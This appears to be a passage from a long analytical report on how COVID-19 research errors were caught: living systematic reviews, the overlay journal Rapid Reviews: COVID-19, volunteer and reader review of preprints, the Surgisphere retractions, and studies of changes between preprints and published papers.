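The team thought these models were suitable for their intended purposes but still wanted hospitals to check them against data from recent local patients, since vaccines, variants and treatments all change the risks.

The 29 low ratings in the final version make the field look slightly better than it was. The public table shows that they came from five of the 310 papers. Seven were for the new models in the list above, and the other 22 came from one study that tested existing models on 411 patients at one British centre. Xie's model is on the list because of that study. Only 2% of the 381 newly developed models had a low rating.

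### What the verdicts changed

A *BMJ* notice, *Update to living systematic review on prediction models* (2021), described the quality of the models as "gradually improving". The later figures partly support this. Between update 3 and the final version, the share of models with a calibration plot rose from 10% to 26%, and the share with no validation of any kind fell from 22% to 16%. Tests of existing models, which the reviewers had asked for, grew from 10% to 37% of the entries. But samples hardly grew, and the median number of events rose only from 69 to 74.

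These gains are hard to attribute to the review. The final version left out diagnostic models and most preprints, which could account for some of the improvement. Researchers also had more patients and more time by late 2020, and guidance on how to build and report such models existed before the pandemic.

There is less evidence about what doctors did. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) reported that some hospitals had used tools that nobody had properly tested. Wynants and colleagues found models in clinical use with no scientific paper describing them, and online calculators whose developers would not share the manuscript. At update 3, 35% of the new models were available in a ready-to-use form such as a web calculator, although all of them were rated at high or unclear risk of bias. The team did not count how often doctors used these models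 or other researchers cited them, so the review does not show how many people heeded its warnings.

Maastricht University says that WHO adopted the team's recommendations, and lists citations in a WHO guideline and in OECD and European Parliament reports. The university is describing its own project, so it is likely to present the project's influence favorably. The citations also don't show that anyone stopped using a bad model.

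The review's ratings did help other researchers choose which models to test. De Jong's team started from the review's list, and so did *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a later study in low- and middle-income countries. Both excluded models based on ratings in individual domains, not the overall rating. When de Jong's team began, every mortality model on the list was rated at high risk of bias in at least one domain, so the team excluded only those rated high for participants, along with models that didn't suit its purpose. The later study excluded models rated high for participants or predictors. A high overall rating for 90% of models is a fair warning to doctors, but it gives little help in choosing among them, and the separate domain ratings were more useful for that.

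### What reviewers could not tell from a paper

A reviewer can see from the paper that eight cases are too few for 40 predictors, or that the controls came from another continent. But PROBAST, like the Cochrane tool for trials, cannot detect invented patients. The review had no integrity check, although one of its reviewers, Wilkinson, later led the INSPECT-SR project.

Several teams took their data from public collections on GitHub and Kaggle, often without giving the version or date. The reviewers could not work out how much these datasets overlapped, so the patients used to test a model might have included some it was trained on.

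Testing a model on patient data that someone else collected gives some protection against false data, because a model built on invented records will probably predict badly for real patients. The testers need a working copy of the model but not the original data. For 69% of the new models in the review's final version, the developers had not published the equation, although some of these models were available as a calculator or scoring chart.

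## Rapid Reviews: COVID-19, a journal that reviewed preprints unasked

The prediction-model team published its final ratings 18 months after its last search. In June 2020 MIT Press and the University of California, Berkeley, announced *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, an overlay journal that would take preprints one at a time and publish expert criticism of them within days. Its editors chose the preprints without asking the authors.

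### How the journal worked

When the journal launched, bioRxiv and medRxiv already held more than 5,800 preprints on the pandemic, according to Inside Higher Ed. The editors narrowed the choice with COVIDScholar, a text-mining tool from UC Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that gathered COVID-19 research from the web. The editor-in-chief, Stefano Bertozzi, described the next steps in a May 2021 talk, which Alves summarises in *Overlay Journals, Overlay Reviews*. PhD students screened the papers for novelty, impact, significance, urgency and media interest. Assistant editors, working in five broad fields from medicine to the humanities, then sent the chosen papers to reviewers. Most of the people involved were volunteers.

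Bertozzi wanted at least two experts to review each paper, and encouraged them to sign their reviews because he thought signing would make them more careful. The editors checked the quality of each review, told the authors that reviews were coming, and published the reviews whether or not they were favorable. If the reviewers thought highly of a paper, the editors could invite its authors to publish it in the journal itself.

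Bertozzi said that authors could respond to their reviews. But two directory entries on preprint review, ASAPbio's *Rapid Reviews COVID-19* and Sciety's *About Rapid Reviews Infectious Diseases*, both list "no" under author response. The Sciety entry covers the successor journal. Perhaps authors could send in replies, but the journal did not regularly publish them.

### The rating scale

Each reviewer wrote a report and rated how well the evidence supported the paper's main claims. The scale compares the paper with a hypothetical ideal study of the same question. The table paraphrases the definitions given on Sciety.

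| Rating | What the reviewer thinks of the claims | Advice to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Very well justified; an ideal study would almost certainly find much the same | Treat as conclusive and act without reservation |
| Reliable | Generally justified; an ideal study would probably agree, and the caveats are minor | Act on it, with some room for later revision |
| Potentially informative | Not strongly justified, but may offer some insight; substantial room for doubt | Act only if the weaknesses are clear and other evidence and theory support it |
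| Not informative | Not substantially justified; nobody can say whether an ideal study would agree | Do not count it as evidence |
| Misleading | Seriously flawed; an ideal study is at least as likely to find the opposite as to agree | Do not use it in any decision |

A reviewer can rate a study "not informative" just because its methods can't support its claims. The lowest rating, "misleading", also requires some reason to think that the conclusion may well be wrong, which usually means knowing other evidence on the question. For a health official, the most important boundary is between "reliable" and "potentially informative", because only the top two ratings mean that officials can act on the study alone.

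### How far the reviewers agreed

*New peer reviews of COVID-19 preprints from the MIT Press journal* (2020), a press release on Science Codex, announced the journal's reviews of ten preprints for August 2020. A second release on Science Codex announced reviews of 12 more for September. The releases give two separate ratings for 20 of these 22 preprints. In these 40 ratings, reviewers chose "strong" ten times, "reliable" 17 times, "potentially informative" ten times, "not informative" twice and "misleading" once.

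The two ratings matched for eight of the 20 preprints, were one step apart for seven, and were two steps apart for five. Pairing the same 40 ratings at random would have produced about six matches. Twenty preprints are too few for a precise estimate. The other two preprints had a single rating each, which may mean that their reviewers agreed. Still, in seven of the 20 cases, one reviewer told officials they could act on the study and the other told them they could not, at least without more evidence.

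Reviewers don't seem to have applied the definitions strictly. Both reviewers of a British study of HIV and COVID-19 deaths rated it "reliable", which means officials can act on it. But according to the journal's summary, the study had extremely few relevant patients, and this and other problems made its policy implications "suspect".

A recent set of reviews from the successor journal, posted on the annotation service Hypothesis in January 2026, shows the same problem more clearly. The preprint under review described very deep genetic sequencing of wastewater in Missouri as an unbiased way to watch for viruses, including new ones. All three reviewers noticed that the software kept only sequences resembling known viruses, so it could discard the new viruses the method was supposed to find. One reviewer also pointed out that only the less strict of the two analysis programs had detected H5N1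 bird flu. The reviewers broadly agreed about the paper's faults, but their ratings were "potentially informative", "reliable" and "strong".

Any one of those ratings reflected the reviewer more than the paper. The written reports were more useful, as were the separate domain ratings in the review of prediction models. But busy officials and journalists are more likely to read the label than the reports.

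Structured elicitation is one way to bring ratings closer together. Reviewers judge a paper alone, discuss their reasons and then judge it again. The repliCATS project's *RR:C19 journal collaboration* describes a plan to test this at the journal between September and December 2021. The organisers would randomly assign reviewers to the usual process or the structured one and pay each $200.

### Promised speed and actual output

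The stated goals for review speed varied. MIT News' *The MIT Press and UC Berkeley launch Rapid Reviews* said the team would produce reviews "in a matter of days", compared with four weeks or more for ordinary peer review. Bertozzi told Inside Higher Ed that a week or two would be ideal. Nick Lindsay, MIT Press's director of journals, later gave a target of two reviews within two weeks, according to Research Information's *Peer review, preprints and a pandemic*.

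Bertozzi counted from the day the editors chose a paper, but a preprint could have been public for months by then. John Ioannidis posted a preprint on the infection fatality rate of COVID-19 in May 2020, and people had been arguing over it for about three months when the journal published its reviews in August. Both reviewers rated it "potentially informative". They found the data useful but thought the rate varied too much between places to support substantial conclusions.

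The journal told ASAPbio that it had no performance metrics yet but would develop them, so its typical speed is hard to establish. *Curating and translating the evidence about SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19* reports that a Johns Hopkins team reviewing COVID-19 papers for doctors and health officials took a median of 30 days from publication. Some ordinary journals were much quicker. *Open science saves lives* cites a median reviewing time of six days for COVID-19 papers up to late April 2020, but adds that nobody knows how thorough the reviews were.

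The small number of reviews was a bigger problem than their speed. Bertozzi had spoken of tools "to support the review of hundreds of preprints per week". In August and September 2020, the journal announced reviews of two or three preprints a week. By Fraser and colleagues' figures, bioRxiv and medRxiv were then receiving about 1,000 COVID-19 preprints a month, so the journal was covering roughly 1% of the COVID-19 preprints from those two servers.

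Software and students could have screened far more papers, but the editors still had to find experts with time to read them. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the preprint server arXiv and coined the term "overlay journal", predicted this difficulty at the launch. He told Inside Higher Ed that the best reviewers were the busiest people in the field and would burn out fairly quickly, while a larger pool would dilute the expertise. Well-known journals had trouble too. At one medical journal, about a third of invited reviewers declined, and the editors sent an average of seven invitations per manuscript during the pandemic, up from six before it.

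### The Yan preprint

The journal's best-known reviews were of a preprint by Li-Meng Yan and three co-authors, which argued that the virus came from a laboratory. Yan, a former researcher at the University of Hong Kong, posted it on 14 September 2020. It listed her affiliations as two organisations linked to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese billionaire. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cloaked Science* traces how the preprint spread.

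Yan used Zenodo, a general research repository hosted by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with an email address can upload a file there, and it appears immediately. bioRxiv would have screened the paper for four or five days before posting it.

| Date | Event | Total views on Zenodo |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2020 | Yan posts the preprint | 156,769 |
| 15 September | Yan discusses it on Fox News, to an estimated 4.85 million viewers | |
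| 16 September | | 404,163 |
| 21 September | Johns Hopkins scientists publish a critical response | |
| 24 September | *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* publishes its reviews | |
| 8 October | Yan posts a second paper | about 850,000 |
| 10 February 2021 | | 1,043,337 |

The scientists Takahiko Koyama, Adam Lauring, Robert Gallo and Marvin Reitz reviewed the preprint for the journal. They concluded that its data and methods did not support its claims, which were "at times baseless". They gave it the lowest rating on the scale, which advises decision-makers to consider the claims misleading. China Daily reported an editorial statement that the reviewers had together debunked three of the paper's claims.

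This took ten days, well within the journal's two-week target. But nearly 40% of the preprint's views up to February 2021 came in its first three days, before anyone could reasonably have found four experts and given them time to read it. *How Li-Meng Yan's challenged claims about China and covid went viral* (Timberg, 2021), in the *Washington Post*, concluded that the scientists' response was unusually quick but not fast enough.

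The reviews also did not appear on Zenodo, where people read the preprint. Lindsay said that preprint servers had begun linking papers to the journal's reviews, but Zenodo had no discussion forum and no label for disputed work. Its staff considered removing the preprint but kept it, partly so that critics could cite a stable version. A reader who followed a link from Twitter to Zenodo would therefore have seen no sign that four experts had rejected the paper.

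Views slowed sharply after the first few days, as they usually do, so the figures can't show whether the reviews had any effect. Yan's second paper, which also replied to academic critics of the first, had about 230,000 views by February 2021, less than a quarter as many as the first. By then Twitter had suspended her first account and Facebook had put warnings on clips of her Fox News interview, so the reviews were at most one of several possible causes of the lower count.

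The reviews were more useful to journalists, who needed something to quote besides the paper. Lindsay said the *New York Times* and other publications were using the journal's reviews as evidence. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, also covered the Yan reviews, which suited the Chinese government's position. The reviewers could not control who quoted them or why, and neither affects whether their criticisms were correct.

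### The successor journal

*Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* won a publishing award in 2022 and then became *Rapid Reviews\Infectious Diseases*, which reviews preprints on any infectious disease. MIT Press still publishes it, and its editorial office remains in Berkeley. The original grant was not meant to last, and Lindsay had said early on that the journal lacked a sustainable business model. The Gates Foundation now pays for it, according to the journal's Bluesky feed. Authors can also submit their own preprints through the journal's website, so some reviews are now requested.

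Each set of reviews opens with a short summary, followed by the ratings and full reports. One set from January 2026 covered a preprint claiming that more than 80% of vaccinated babies born to mothers with hepatitis B had a hidden infection. A reviewer who rated it "potentially informative" wanted the same test run on many blood samples from babies of healthy mothers, by people who did not know which samples were which. A very sensitive test can give false positives, so without those samples nobody can tell how many of the infections were real. Readers also learn from the summary that current vaccination remains highly effective at preventing overt chronic infection, which a worried parent would need to know and might not gather from the preprint.

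The journal's Bluesky feed announced reviews of 25 preprints between 26 August and 5 November 2025, or about two and a half a week, almost exactly the pace of August and September 2020. None received a rating below "potentially informative". The journal may have chosen to advertise the better papers, but this evidence suggests that it now mostly confirms decent work and does little debunking.

Counts of the journal's total output differ. Sciety's *Evaluated articles* listed 549 preprints in December 2025, while its *Latest preprint reviews* ran to 67 pages of ten in June 2026, or at most 670 preprints. The second list had the same number of pages in March, so it had grown by fewer than ten preprints in about three months. Either the journal had slowed sharply or Sciety was missing some of its reviews. Even the higher total, which includes many papers on other diseases, is less than 1% of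 the 68,150 COVID-19 preprints that Whitaker and colleagues counted for 2020 to 2022.

### Whether to review papers unasked

Authors have some reason to object to reviews they didn't request. They post a preprint partly to get comments before they finish it, and the journal may label that draft "misleading". Ginsparg thought that servers might need to warn authors of this when they upload a paper. He also asked what would happen after a revision, and Bertozzi said only that the journal might review the new version. The objection is stronger because reviewers disagreed widely, so a paper's rating depends partly on who agrees to review it.

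Other publishers give authors more control. JMIRx, a group of overlay journals, reviews a preprint only if the authors opt in. In late 2020 the life sciences journal *eLife* was moving to public reviews of preprints, but if it rejected a paper, it let the authors delay posting the review until another journal had published the paper. These rules are easier on authors, but they would be useless against a paper like Yan's, because authors who expect a bad review can decline it or keep it hidden during the months when people are reading the preprint.

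The journal was right to review preprints without asking for consent. Posting a preprint already invites the public to read it, and a signed review with reasons is fairer than most of the comments a prominent paper gets on social media. But the journal should have guaranteed authors a published reply beside the review and a second review of any substantial revision. Both would have taken reviewers' time, which was already scarce.

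Critics can also draw attention to a bad paper that few people would otherwise have read. The Johns Hopkins group worried about this before it responded to Yan. One of its members, Nancy Connell, told CNN that they "thought for a long time whether to do it", and went ahead because the paper was visibly spreading. The preprint had more than 400,000 views by the time the journal's reviews appeared, so the reviews could hardly have made it much better known. The risk is greater for an obscure paper. The only "misleading" rating in the first two releases went to a laboratory study of how coronaviruses leave cells, and most decision-makers probably first heard of the study from a press release warning them not to act on it.

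The journal's thin coverage would matter less if it had picked the preprints that most people were reading. Altmetric scores measure mentions in the news and on social media. By the end of 2021, only 312 medRxiv preprints had scored above 1,000, and all but one were about COVID-19. At two and a half preprints a week, the journal could have reviewed well over half of these by then. Nobody can tell on the first day which preprints will spread, but view counts soon show it, and Yan's preprint had passed 150,000 views within a day.

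The journal's criteria included media interest, but also novelty and a broad range of subjects. Its September 2020 list included an argument about US employment law and a study of how the 2009 swine flu outbreak affected an election in Mexico. The reviewers rated both papers highly, though doctors had no urgent need for either review.

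## Volunteer preprint reviews, journal clubs and reader comments

*Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* was always short of expert reviewers. Other projects hoped volunteers would relieve the shortage. One signed up more than 2,000 scientists, but by early 2021 journal editors had invited only about a tenth of them to review anything. Readers who weren't part of any project exposed two of the most prominent errors of 2020, one in a preprint about HIV and the other in a pair of papers that had passed peer review at leading journals.

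### Four organised efforts

| Effort | Who reviewed | How they chose papers | Form of a review | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak Science Rapid PREreview | Any registered researcher | Reviewer's own choice, or a request from another user | Multiple-choice questions and two optional comments | About 80 reviews in the first months |
| Sinai Immunology Review Project | Staff and students at a New York medical school | From the preprints posted daily on bioRxiv and medRxiv | Main findings, limitations and significance | More than 100 reviews at an early count |
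| Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium | More than 60 academics and trainees, led from Johns Hopkins | Teams screened 54,192 papers for the most important | Structured summary with a short verdict | 527 reviews from April to December 2020, 132 of them of preprints |
| COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative | More than 2,000 volunteers | Journal editors invited them | Journal report within five working days | Between about 4 and 36 reports at a count in 2020 |

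Outbreak Science Rapid PREreview opened in December 2019, just before the pandemic, with money from the Wellcome Trust, according to Research Professional News. Its founders, Johansson and Saderi, wrote in *Open peer-review platform for COVID-19 preprints* that they wanted to help scientists, journalists and health officials find the most important preprints. Reviewers answered each question with "yes", "no", "unsure" or "not applicable". According to PREreview, one of the two groups behind the site, "yes" always meant something good, such as available data, and a bar chart showed the combined answers from all reviewers.

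Such a chart is quick to read, but it gives every answer the same weight. A study with open data, clear methods and a new result but no control group might get three favourable bars and one unfavourable, even if the missing control group makes the result worthless.

The questionnaire took much less writing than a normal review, but reviewers still had to read the paper, and few people filled it in. Pandemic PACT's *Outbreak Science Rapid PREreview*, a record of one of the project's grants, reports about 500 users, 80 reviews and more than 230 requests for reviews in the first few months. More than 400 users had therefore reviewed nothing, and there were nearly three requests for every review.

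By the summer of 2021, PREreview offered the questionnaire on its general platform, alongside full-length reviews. It also ran live-streamed journal clubs, where researchers discussed a preprint and published a joint review (Science Editor, 2021).

The Sinai project worked much like a permanent journal club. Mount Sinai's *Students, Postdoctoral Fellows, and Faculty Team Up to Advance Immunology Research* describes a group drawn from the medical school's immunology institute. Its members posted their reviews under an open licence, and many of the reviews appeared as comments beneath the preprints. They also wrote three short commentaries a week for *Nature Reviews Immunology* on the findings they thought most promising. The group had advantages over an open website because its students could consult experienced immunologists and had reason to read the papers for their own training.

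The Johns Hopkins team was more selective. It reviewed about one in every hundred papers it screened, according to its own account, *Curating and translating the evidence about SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19*. Three-quarters of the papers it reviewed were already in journals, because the team's readers needed the best evidence, whatever its source. The other 132 were preprints, reviewed over almost nine months at a rate of between three and four a week, hardly more than *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* managed. The team doubted that such labour-intensive work could continue in the long term.

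### Volunteers without invitations

In April 2020 a group of publishers including PLOS, *eLife* and the Royal Society asked more scientists to join a shared pool of journal reviewers. Hurst and Greaves (2021), in *COVID-19 Rapid Review cross-publisher initiative*, explain that the leading experts on the virus were being asked to review nearly every submission. Volunteers promised to deliver reviews within five working days and agreed that publishers could pass on their names and reports if a rejected paper moved to another journal.

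About 1,500 people signed up within days. *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis* (Waltman, Pinfield and colleagues, 2021) reports a final total of more than 2,000 people from 110 countries.

Editors made little use of the volunteer reviewers. *Creating a rapid reviewer pool…..and trying to use it* (Greaves and Treadway, 2020) reports that the publishers had directly invited 119 of about 1,800 volunteers (about 7%) by 2 October 2020. A conference poster, *Speeding up peer review and manuscript publication during COVID19* (Greaves, Treadway and Caswell), gives the figure as 10% and adds that "out of those 2% have submitted a report". Taken literally, this means about four reports, or 36 if the 2% refers to the whole pool. No rejected paper had moved from one publisher to another.

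The volunteers may have been qualified to review, since editors evidently wanted some of them and found them outside the initiative. About 15% of the volunteers answered a survey, and 47% of those had received invitations to review COVID-19 papers outside the initiative, compared with 21% from the journals taking part in it. The true shares may be lower, because people who answer surveys are probably more active than those who don't.

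The list was hard to use because editors had to pick one suitable person out of 1,800. Respondents thought more detail on the volunteers' expertise, or a link to their publications, would have helped. Hurst and Greaves also suspected that some editors were reluctant to use volunteers at all. An editor who already knows a few reliable reviewers has little reason to risk using a stranger on an urgent paper, even if the familiar reviewers are overworked.

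### Why editors wanted names

The organisers then tried to get the volunteers to review preprints. PREreview emailed more than 1,700 of them, inviting them to fill in its review questionnaire. If editors could see these reviews when a preprint was submitted, they could reject weak papers sooner and save their experts for the promising ones. In the survey of volunteers, 12% said they had commented on COVID-19 preprints, and 8% had done so on PREreview.

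According to an ASAPbio page on the project, editors said that before they trusted such reviews they would need the reviewer's name, affiliation and expertise, and an explicit statement that the reviewer had no competing interests. PREreview let people sign with a pseudonym, and asked them about competing interests only through a general code of conduct that they accepted when they registered.

The editors' demands were reasonable. In ordinary peer review, editors know who the reviewer is, even if the authors don't, so they can tell a specialist's doubt from a beginner's misunderstanding and can discount praise from a friend or an attack from a rival. With a pseudonymous review, they have to redo much of the reviewer's work to find out whether the criticism is right.

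Anonymity also protects reviewers, since a graduate student who criticises a senior professor's preprint may later need that professor's support for a job or grant. The platform could have satisfied both sides by confirming reviewers' identities and interests and disclosing them only to editors. It already required users to log in with ORCID, a registry of researchers, and had controls to stop one person from reviewing the same preprint under two identities.

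Knowing who wrote a criticism matters less when anyone can check it. Readers can check for themselves whether a table gives an impossible standard deviation, but a comment that a control group seems unsuitable is more credible from an epidemiologist.

Editors also wanted an automatic alert when a paper they were handling had reviews, which suggests they rarely saw those reviews. The organisers had planned to count the editors who regularly used a dashboard of reviewed COVID-19 preprints, but Hurst and Greaves's report does not include that number. At the end of 2021, Waltman and colleagues still described preprint review initiatives as "small-scale and experimental".

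### The HIV-insertion preprint

Readers acted much faster on a preprint that alarmed them. On 31 January 2020, a team in Delhi posted a paper on bioRxiv about the spike protein that the new virus uses to enter cells. The team had found four short stretches of the protein that it believed were absent from other coronaviruses. All four resembled parts of HIV, and the team wrote that this was unlikely to be a coincidence. Many people took the paper as evidence that somebody had engineered the virus.

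Scientists replied within hours, in the comments on bioRxiv and on Twitter. Trevor Bedford, who studies how viruses evolve at the Fred Hutchinson centre in Seattle, pointed out that a simple database search matched sequences this short to a huge variety of organisms.

Some arithmetic shows why. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences of six. If all were equally common, a particular one would turn up by chance about

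10,000,000,000 ÷ 64,000,000 ≈ 156 times

in a database of ten billion amino acids. HIV is an especially likely match because it mutates quickly and researchers have sequenced it so often that the databases hold an enormous number of variants.

*HIV-1 did not contribute to the 2019-nCoV genome*, published later that February by Xiao, Li and colleagues, found that three of the four stretches also appear in a bat coronavirus, so not all of them were new.

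The Delhi team withdrew the preprint on 2 February, saying it would revise the paper in response to comments on its methods and interpretation. Fraser and colleagues counted 129 comments on the preprint and 16,608 tweets, making it the fourth most tweeted COVID-19 preprint on bioRxiv and medRxiv up to October 2020. The claim remained on social media after the withdrawal, but anyone who followed a link to bioRxiv could now see that the team had withdrawn the paper.

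This was close to the best case for reader comments. The virus's genome and the protein databases were public, so critics could repeat the search in minutes without the authors' help. The authors also accepted the criticism, whereas Li-Meng Yan did not accept criticism of her preprint, which stayed online.

### Surgisphere

In the second case, nobody outside the company that supplied the data could check them. Surgisphere, a small firm in Illinois, said it had collected electronic records from hundreds of hospitals around the world. Its founder, Sapan Desai, co-wrote two papers based on these records. The first, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May 2020, covered 8,910 patients and found no sign that certain common blood pressure drugs raised the risk of dying from COVID-19.

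The second, published in *The Lancet* on 22 May, covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals. It reported that patients given hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug President Trump had promoted, were more likely to die, even after adjustment for differences between the groups. Three days later WHO announced that it had suspended the hydroxychloroquine arm of its SOLIDARITY trial.

On 28 May James Watson, a statistician at a tropical medicine research unit in Bangkok, released an open letter to the authors and *The Lancet*, signed by more than 100 scientists and doctors. It asked for the data or an independent check of them, and listed reasons for doubt:

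- The paper named none of the hospitals or countries that had supplied records, and its authors had refused a request for the names.
- The African figures implied that hospitals working with Surgisphere had treated about a quarter of all the continent's recorded cases and 40% of its deaths, and had kept detailed electronic records of them.
- Patients' characteristics, such as smoking and other illnesses, varied surprisingly little between continents.
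- Average doses of hydroxychloroquine were higher than US regulators recommended, although most of the patients were in North America.

On the same day, *The Guardian* reported that the paper gave 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the whole country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere said it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong category, and *The Lancet* printed a correction that left the main findings unchanged.

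That explanation did not satisfy the critics, and both journals issued expressions of concern in early June. Desai's co-authors on the *Lancet* paper commissioned an outside audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. On 4 June the three co-authors retracted the *Lancet* paper because they could no longer vouch for the data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* paper was retracted the same day, with a statement that not all its authors had been given access to the raw data. WHO had restarted its hydroxychloroquine arm the day before.

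Peer reviewers rarely see raw data, which helps explain why they missed a problem in the database. But they could have noticed some of the oddities listed in the letter just by reading the paper, and could have found the Australian error by checking a public count of deaths. *The Lancet* later tightened its rules to require that more than one author had accessed and verified the data. Nobody outside the company has established what the database contained. The journals retracted the papers because the authors could not show that the data were real. The ivermectin critics later proposed a similar standard for meta-analyses.

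The two papers drew very different amounts of scrutiny. *The Lancet* retracted its hydroxychloroquine paper 13 days after publishing it. The other paper had been out for almost four weeks before the open letter appeared, and doubts about it became serious only after the *Lancet* paper had drawn attention to Surgisphere. The other paper's finding was reassuring and fitted other studies, so readers had less reason to examine it. The *Lancet* paper was about a politically contentious drug and had disrupted clinical trials, which gave the people running those trials a strong reason to examine it closely.

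### Why most preprints got no comments

In Fraser and colleagues' sample of bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints, 15.9% of those on COVID-19 had at least one comment, compared with 3.1% of those on other subjects. About 8,600 of the COVID-19 preprints had none. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) reports comments on 7.3% of all 52,736 preprints that the two servers posted in 2020.

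Even among preprints with comments, a few received far more than the rest. The ten most discussed COVID-19 preprints had 1,364 comments, an average of about 136 each, and 582 of these were on a survey of antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Carneiro and colleagues found 5,386 comments on 2,977 less discussed preprints, an average of 1.8 each.

Most comments were brief, with a median length of 43 words and an average of 99, compared with 477 for a published journal review. Of 1,125 comments by outside readers about a preprint's content, 62% contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, but only 9% openly questioned a conclusion. No more than 21 offered new data or analyses. Organised groups wrote 75 of the 1,125, and 54 of those came from the Sinai project. These were far more thorough, with a median of 426 words, and all but one contained a criticism, correction or suggestion.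 The sample excluded the 34 preprints with more than 20 comments, so these figures don't cover the most heavily discussed preprints.

The simplest explanation for the concentration is that people comment on what they read. Suppose one reader in 5,000 posts a serious criticism. The chance that a preprint with n readers gets at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ

With 500 readers that is about 10%, and with 20,000 it is 98%. News coverage and tweets bring in readers, and once an argument starts, it brings in more.

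Critics also have reason to prefer famous papers. Carefully reviewing a preprint that nobody has read takes as long as reviewing one in the headlines, but it brings the reviewer little credit and has little effect. All ten of the most discussed preprints were online by the end of April 2020, although the monthly number of new COVID-19 preprints on the two servers peaked in May. The early ones had longer to collect comments, but Fraser and colleagues found that commenting became less common as the pandemic went on. Readers were probably dividing their attention among more papers.

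This is partly a sensible use of scarce time, because an error does more harm in a paper that many people believe. But a little-known trial with few critical readers can still change a treatment recommendation through a meta-analysis, and the Egyptian ivermectin preprint was online for eight months before a student exposed it. A long comment thread also doesn't show that a paper is wrong. One of the ten most discussed preprints argued that a mutation had made the virus more transmissible, and later work supported this.

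Public comments are only part of the feedback authors get. Rzayeva, Henriques and colleagues (2023), in *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors*, surveyed 673 authors, and 53% had received some response to their preprint. More than half of the feedback was private, most often by email. Only about 7% of the authors they contacted took part, and those who had received useful comments may have been more willing to respond. Private criticism can improve the next version, but until it appears, other readers don't know that anyone has found a problem.

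Authors also changed their papers less in response to preprint feedback than in response to journal review. Across the whole survey, 1.9% made major changes to their results because of preprint feedback and 10.1% because of journal review. This is partly because fewer authors received preprint feedback. Among those who received each kind and answered the question, the shares were 5.3% and 19.1%. Journal reviewers may have found more serious problems, but they also had more power, since an author who ignores them may not get published.

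A journal editor has to find reviewers for every paper that passes the first screening, even if it looks uninteresting. Nobody had that duty for preprints, but F1000, a publisher that posts papers first and arranges open reviews afterwards, took it on for everything it published. Waltman and colleagues found that, of the 364 COVID-19 articles F1000 published from January 2020 to April 2021, 178 had passed review and 182 had not, either because reviewers still had objections or because the process was unfinished. Articles that passed typically took two to three months to do so.

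## How many errors each mechanism caught

Nobody knows how many errors the COVID-19 literature contained, so nobody can say what share of them the living reviews, rapid reviewers and volunteers found. The evidence is indirect. Several teams compared preprints with their later journal versions, and others counted retractions. The conclusions mostly stayed the same, and journals retracted very few papers, but neither result shows that errors were rare.

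### How much preprints changed

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with those of their journal versions. Nearly half of the preprints were about COVID-19. Four readers marked the changes in meaning and graded their effect on each paper's main conclusions. They found a distinct change to a main conclusion in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the others, but only one journal abstract contradicted its preprint.

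Many of the changes were not corrections. The most common change was a new finding, and the COVID-19 studies had often added patients. The sample was also unusual because it covered only papers that had reached a journal by the end of April 2020, when just 4% of COVID-19 preprints had done so. Half of the COVID-19 papers reached a journal in 19 days or less, which left journals little time to ask for more changes.

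Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, compared versions of 139 studies of treatments, lockdowns and other measures. The results changed in 30% of the studies and the abstract's conclusion in 24%, but the team counted a conclusion as changed even if the only difference was an added or dropped expression of doubt. In a third of the studies whose results changed, the sample size had changed too, so new data may explain the difference.

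Randomised trials often changed in their details between preprint and publication, but their conclusions hardly ever did. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 119 trials posted as preprints in 2021 and later published. The outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed in 65 of them, but the main conclusion changed in only two. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on the 109 COVID-NMA trials whose interpretation did not change. In 81, every outcome matched. Nine had revised counts of patients or events, which altered the estimates only slightly, and 14 articles included an outcome that the preprint had left out.

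Davidson and colleagues also summarise a comparison by Bero and colleagues of 67 clinical studies from March to October 2020. The comparison found only marginal changes in the outcomes reported and in spin (distorted interpretation of the results).

Guideline panels need to know whether including preprints would change a decision. A study from the *BMJ* living review team tested this on eight treatments. It pooled the trials with and without unpublished preprints one, three and six months after the first result, and again in August 2021, which gave 60 comparisons. In 58 of them, both versions led to the same conclusion about whether the treatment helped, harmed or made no important difference. The certainty of the evidence differed in nine comparisons, and in six of those the difference was large enough to affect a decision.

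Preprints did not always improve the evidence. Six months after the first results for tocilizumab and similar drugs, including preprints raised the certainty from low to moderate that these drugs reduce deaths. At the same stage for ivermectin, the analysis with preprints suggested that the drug kept patients off ventilators, while the analysis without them suggested no important effect, though both estimates were imprecise.

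Davidson's separate comparison of preprint and journal trials within 37 meta-analyses was inconclusive, partly because it had little data. According to CRESS, the Paris research centre where she worked, the comparison included 44 preprints and 70 journal articles, or about three trials per meta-analysis.

### Why agreement does not show that a paper is right

All these comparisons use the journal version as the standard, but a preprint and an article can share the same error. The share of preprints that journals correct depends on two unknown quantities:

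share corrected = e × d

Here e is the share of preprints with a serious error, and d is the share of those errors that somebody corrects before publication. The main conclusion changed in 2 of the 119 trials from 2021 (1.7%). If both changes were corrections, it could be that 2% of the preprints had serious errors and journals corrected 85% of them, or that 34% had serious errors and journals corrected only 5%.

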